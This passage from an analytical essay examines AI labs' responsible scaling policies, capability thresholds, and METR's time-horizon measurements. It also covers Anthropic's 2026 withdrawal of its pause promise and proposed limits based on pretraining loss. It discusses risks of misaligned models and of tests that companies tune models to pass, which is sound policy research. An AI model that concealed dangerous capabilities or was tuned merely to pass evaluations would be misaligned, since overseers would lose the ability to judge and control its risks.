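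He also asked what anyone would do if the tests did trigger. Even if the leading companies announced that they could not proceed safely, small research groups might not be far behind them. He did not expect the problems to be easy to fix, and he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether alignment research was making progress, which they would need to do to know when it was safe to start again.

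Anthropic did have a plan for pausing its own training, though Soares was asking about all AI companies. It would not resume training until it had defined the next level and put the required security in place, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

After a quick reading, he ranked Anthropic's policy first, OpenAI's a close second, and Meta's last. He would have given every company an F, though he thought some policies were much better than others. He accepted thresholds in principle and wanted governments to set limits on computing power and, more generally, on capabilities. He also wanted them to monitor chips, stop the development of better ones, and have independent actuaries estimate the risk each company poses. Unlike a company's threshold, a government's would bind the small groups as well as the leaders, but it would still depend on tests that Barnett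 and Thiergart consider unreliable.

### The supporters' case

The people who designed these policies did not claim they were enough. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, argues that good policies, widely adopted, would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual. METR still expected voluntary promises to be insufficient, and after complaints from readers it added that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation. It also conceded that developers might not be able to build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms, which is much of what Barnett and Thiergart argued a year later. METR thought the policies would still give companies a reason to improve their safeguards and regulators some practice to build on.

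In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky addressed Soares's complaint that companies scale by default. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would already be a global pause covering better algorithms and chips as well as larger models. Many people did not share his views, but he thought they could still accept a pause under stated conditions. He thought that once they had agreed to prepare for a pause, they could tighten the conditions later.

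This is a good answer to the charge that companies should just stop, because it explains why someone who wants them to stop might still work on thresholds. It does little to address the worry about missed warnings. Karnofsky himself found it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale, or a better way of using an existing model, could result in a model that poses catastrophic risks. But he was unsure whether a partial pause would help, because a temporary ban on large training runs alone might let chips and algorithms keep improving and lead to a burst of very fast progress when it ended. Even so, he thought an American law against such runs would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until there was a convincing way to limit the risks.

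Other supporters argued that anyone calling for a pause needs to say what would end it, and that companies and governments can act on stated conditions more easily than on a general demand to stop. But conditions for resuming are harder to write than conditions for stopping. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a published dialogue between two people who disagreed about the policies, the sceptic pointed out that companies would work hard to pass any test required for the next model. A test that is informative about an ordinary model may reveal little about one that a company has adjusted until it passes. The other participant believed that testers could detect approaching danger if models grew in small steps, but agreed that tests for resuming were very tricky.

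METR also suggested that a cautious developer might keep going in some circumstances if rivals' models posed unacceptable risks and every other way of stopping them had failed. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy allowed a similar exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. METR and Anthropic are honest about competition here, but they largely concede Soares's point, since these clauses allow a company to continue in the situation he described.

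Christiano made the most confident defence, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He saw a "well over 90%" chance that Anthropic's next threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, and expected stronger signs of danger to appear before anything catastrophic happened. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, though this assumed international regulation as well as voluntary promises. He accepted that a remaining 1% risk of extinction would hardly be "responsible", and that a global, enforced pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further. He also suggested that governments could make surprises less likely by limiting how fast effective compute grows. In the example above, this would shorten the steps between models.

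Critics warned of dangers that nobody has thought of. Christiano called this a valid concern but replied that critics could not shift the burden of proof "by fiat". They would have to persuade companies and governments that such a danger could cause harm before a company stopped. He saw a small but real risk even below Anthropic's next threshold, and would have voted for a lower one.

Christiano was closer to MIRI on Soares's question than his estimate of a tenfold reduction in risk suggests. He thought almost all the risk comes from failing to manage dangers after they have appeared, and only a little from failing to detect them. But he expected clear evidence of danger to make a long pause much easier to get, and gave perhaps a 50% chance that the world could then hold off for many years, even without a technical solution. The commenter who had challenged the tenfold figure doubted that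 a few years' pause would make alignment tractable, and after some argument put the reduction at about 1.25-fold. A 10% risk would fall to 1% on Christiano's estimate and to 8% on the commenter's. Christiano's estimate requires companies and governments to agree that the danger has appeared and then to stop, and Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay gives reasons to doubt this.

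## What has happened since 2022 to warnings and thresholds?

To see whether AI abilities jump, researchers need a scale that works for both weak and strong models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed one for METR based on how long a task takes a person. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks mostly in software and machine learning, and gave AI models the same tasks. They estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon.

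### Steady growth on average

METR (2026) assumes that a model's chance of success *p* falls as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which can be much shorter than *h*. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about one hour. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

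Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the estimates with a larger set of 228 tasks. The long-run figure stayed the same, but the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
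|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published a further update in November 2026. Citing The Information, the technology reporter Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

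The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks most like a jump. The time horizon grew 2.25-fold in two and a half months, while a doubling time of 131 days would have given about 1.5-fold. But when METR recalculated without the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, roughly on trend. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the difference only shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

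Those few tasks show how an average can rise smoothly while individual abilities jump. Opus 4.5 never succeeded on a task that involves training a small chatbot, and Opus 4.6 always did. On another task, which asks for a formula that fits some data, the success rate rose from 0% to 83%. GPT-5's results were also uneven, even across tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who had forecast the horizon perfectly would still not have known which tasks would fall in which group. A company that sets a threshold for weapons advice has the same problem, because it needs to know when one particular ability will arrive.

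Researchers had argued about such leaps in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), listed tasks on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method had produced most of the leaps. If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right, smooth progress on each digit looks like a leap, as in the earlier example of a project that needs five abilities at once. This is a good reason to track finer measures, but it is less comforting about weapons, since someone who gets nine of ten essential steps right has no weapon until they get the tenth right too.

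### Faster growth and a failing ruler

AI capabilities have improved faster without an obvious jump. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and it found that the best score on this index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

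A runaway would probably begin with AI that speeds up AI research, and the companies' evidence on this is mixed. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 models.

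EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated scores on an Anthropic index had improved 1.9 times as fast since that month as before, and that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, but the redactions meant that any warning in that evidence would have reached very few people.

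Meanwhile, the best models have been getting too capable for the tests. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". METR's update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

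Researchers know the pace of AI capability growth better than they know the level any model has reached. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A steady trend is enough to count against the claim of sudden jumps, but capability thresholds depend on the level, which is poorly measured.

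### How the forecasters did

Bourgon admitted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. This supports the view that progress is hard to foresee, but it also suggests that MIRI's own theory did not help them foresee it.

People who forecast from the trend have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. The best model then was GPT-5, at a little over two hours on the tasks METR was using. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, put her median for the end of the year at 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought this forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra appears to have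 reached the top of her range, about one working week, by November, though on a different set of tasks. These forecasts were off by a factor of a few on a smooth curve. Such errors are much smaller than the jump that *AGI Ruin* describes, but they could easily use up a safety buffer.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also forecast whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16% and Christiano at most 8%, as Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

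Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is only weak evidence that he is right about AI. If an observer had thought the two men equally likely to be right, and took Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8% as exact forecasts, the outcome would make the odds two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved the sixth, which counted as the hardest that year. The early gold medal shows that progress in mathematics was faster than Christiano expected, but not that it came in one step.

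### Thresholds in use

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. It had not concluded that the model was dangerous. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with Claude's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

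This is good evidence in favor of thresholds. Anthropic treated an inconclusive test as a reason for more protection, much as Barnett and Thiergart's advice on conservative red lines would suggest. But it had the required safeguards ready and could release the model on schedule, so the episode did not show whether it would stop if they were not ready.

Few outsiders thought the companies' promises were strong. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. One common weakness was the lack of a systematic search for unidentified risks, the gap that most worries MIRI.

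### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which in February 2026 dropped the promise to pause, also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Besides the roadmap, the policy relies on regular reports in which Anthropic describes the risks of its models and explains why it considers those risks acceptable.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the revision. It said the science of testing was too weak to show whether its models had crossed some thresholds they had come near. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that promises by a single company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the revision partly by arguing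 that people should feel free to change commitments that aren't working.

Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. His worry about slowly rising danger is close to the argument of Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay, since a company that reassesses the risks in each report has to decide every time whether the signs are bad enough.

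Competition seems to have been the main reason Anthropic loosened its policy. Weak measurement alone does not explain the change, because in May 2025 the same uncertainty had led Anthropic to add safeguards. It became a reason to loosen the policy only when the next safeguards were too expensive or difficult for one company to adopt while its rivals continued. Anthropic did not cite a sudden jump in ability, and no jump around that time can be clearly distinguished from noise in the measurements. The speed of progress may still have played a part. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples during a six-month laboratory trial, so the result describes a model that the company has already replaced. Soares had asked in 2023 what anyone would do once the alarm sounded and small groups were close behind, and in 2026 Anthropic said it would not promise to stop alone.

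Companies can sometimes pause despite competition. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that their company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", as The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

In October 2026 METR, an outside group, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A low risk estimate based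 on limited capabilities will stop holding as models improve, and the trend in time horizons suggests that this could happen quickly.

In November Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. No such jump is on record. His doubt is still hard to answer, because a run of correct negative results is weak evidence of how a test would perform on the first dangerous model.

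### A limit on prediction error

Given the problems with tests of ability, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies watch how well a language model predicts the next fragment of a text during pretraining, the first stage of training. This is easier to measure than ability. The model's loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of two means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

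OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), OpenAI's models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki suggests that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor their models has reached a stated milestone.

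*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. According to figures in his post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Kaplan warns that if companies limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Each company also measures loss on its own code, so nobody can directly compare figures across companies.

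OpenAI's history makes the first objection serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR's time horizon for those models had already risen from under four minutes with GPT-4 to more than three and a half hours with GPT-5. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have missed nearly all of that gain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as ability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

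Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. This is a narrower claim than that abilities appear suddenly, and the evidence since 2022 supports it much better. It also weakens Pachocki's proposal less than it weakens a capability threshold, because a company can refuse to go below a given loss without knowing what abilities a model would have there. But someone still has to choose the limit, and nobody knows how far any given loss is from danger.
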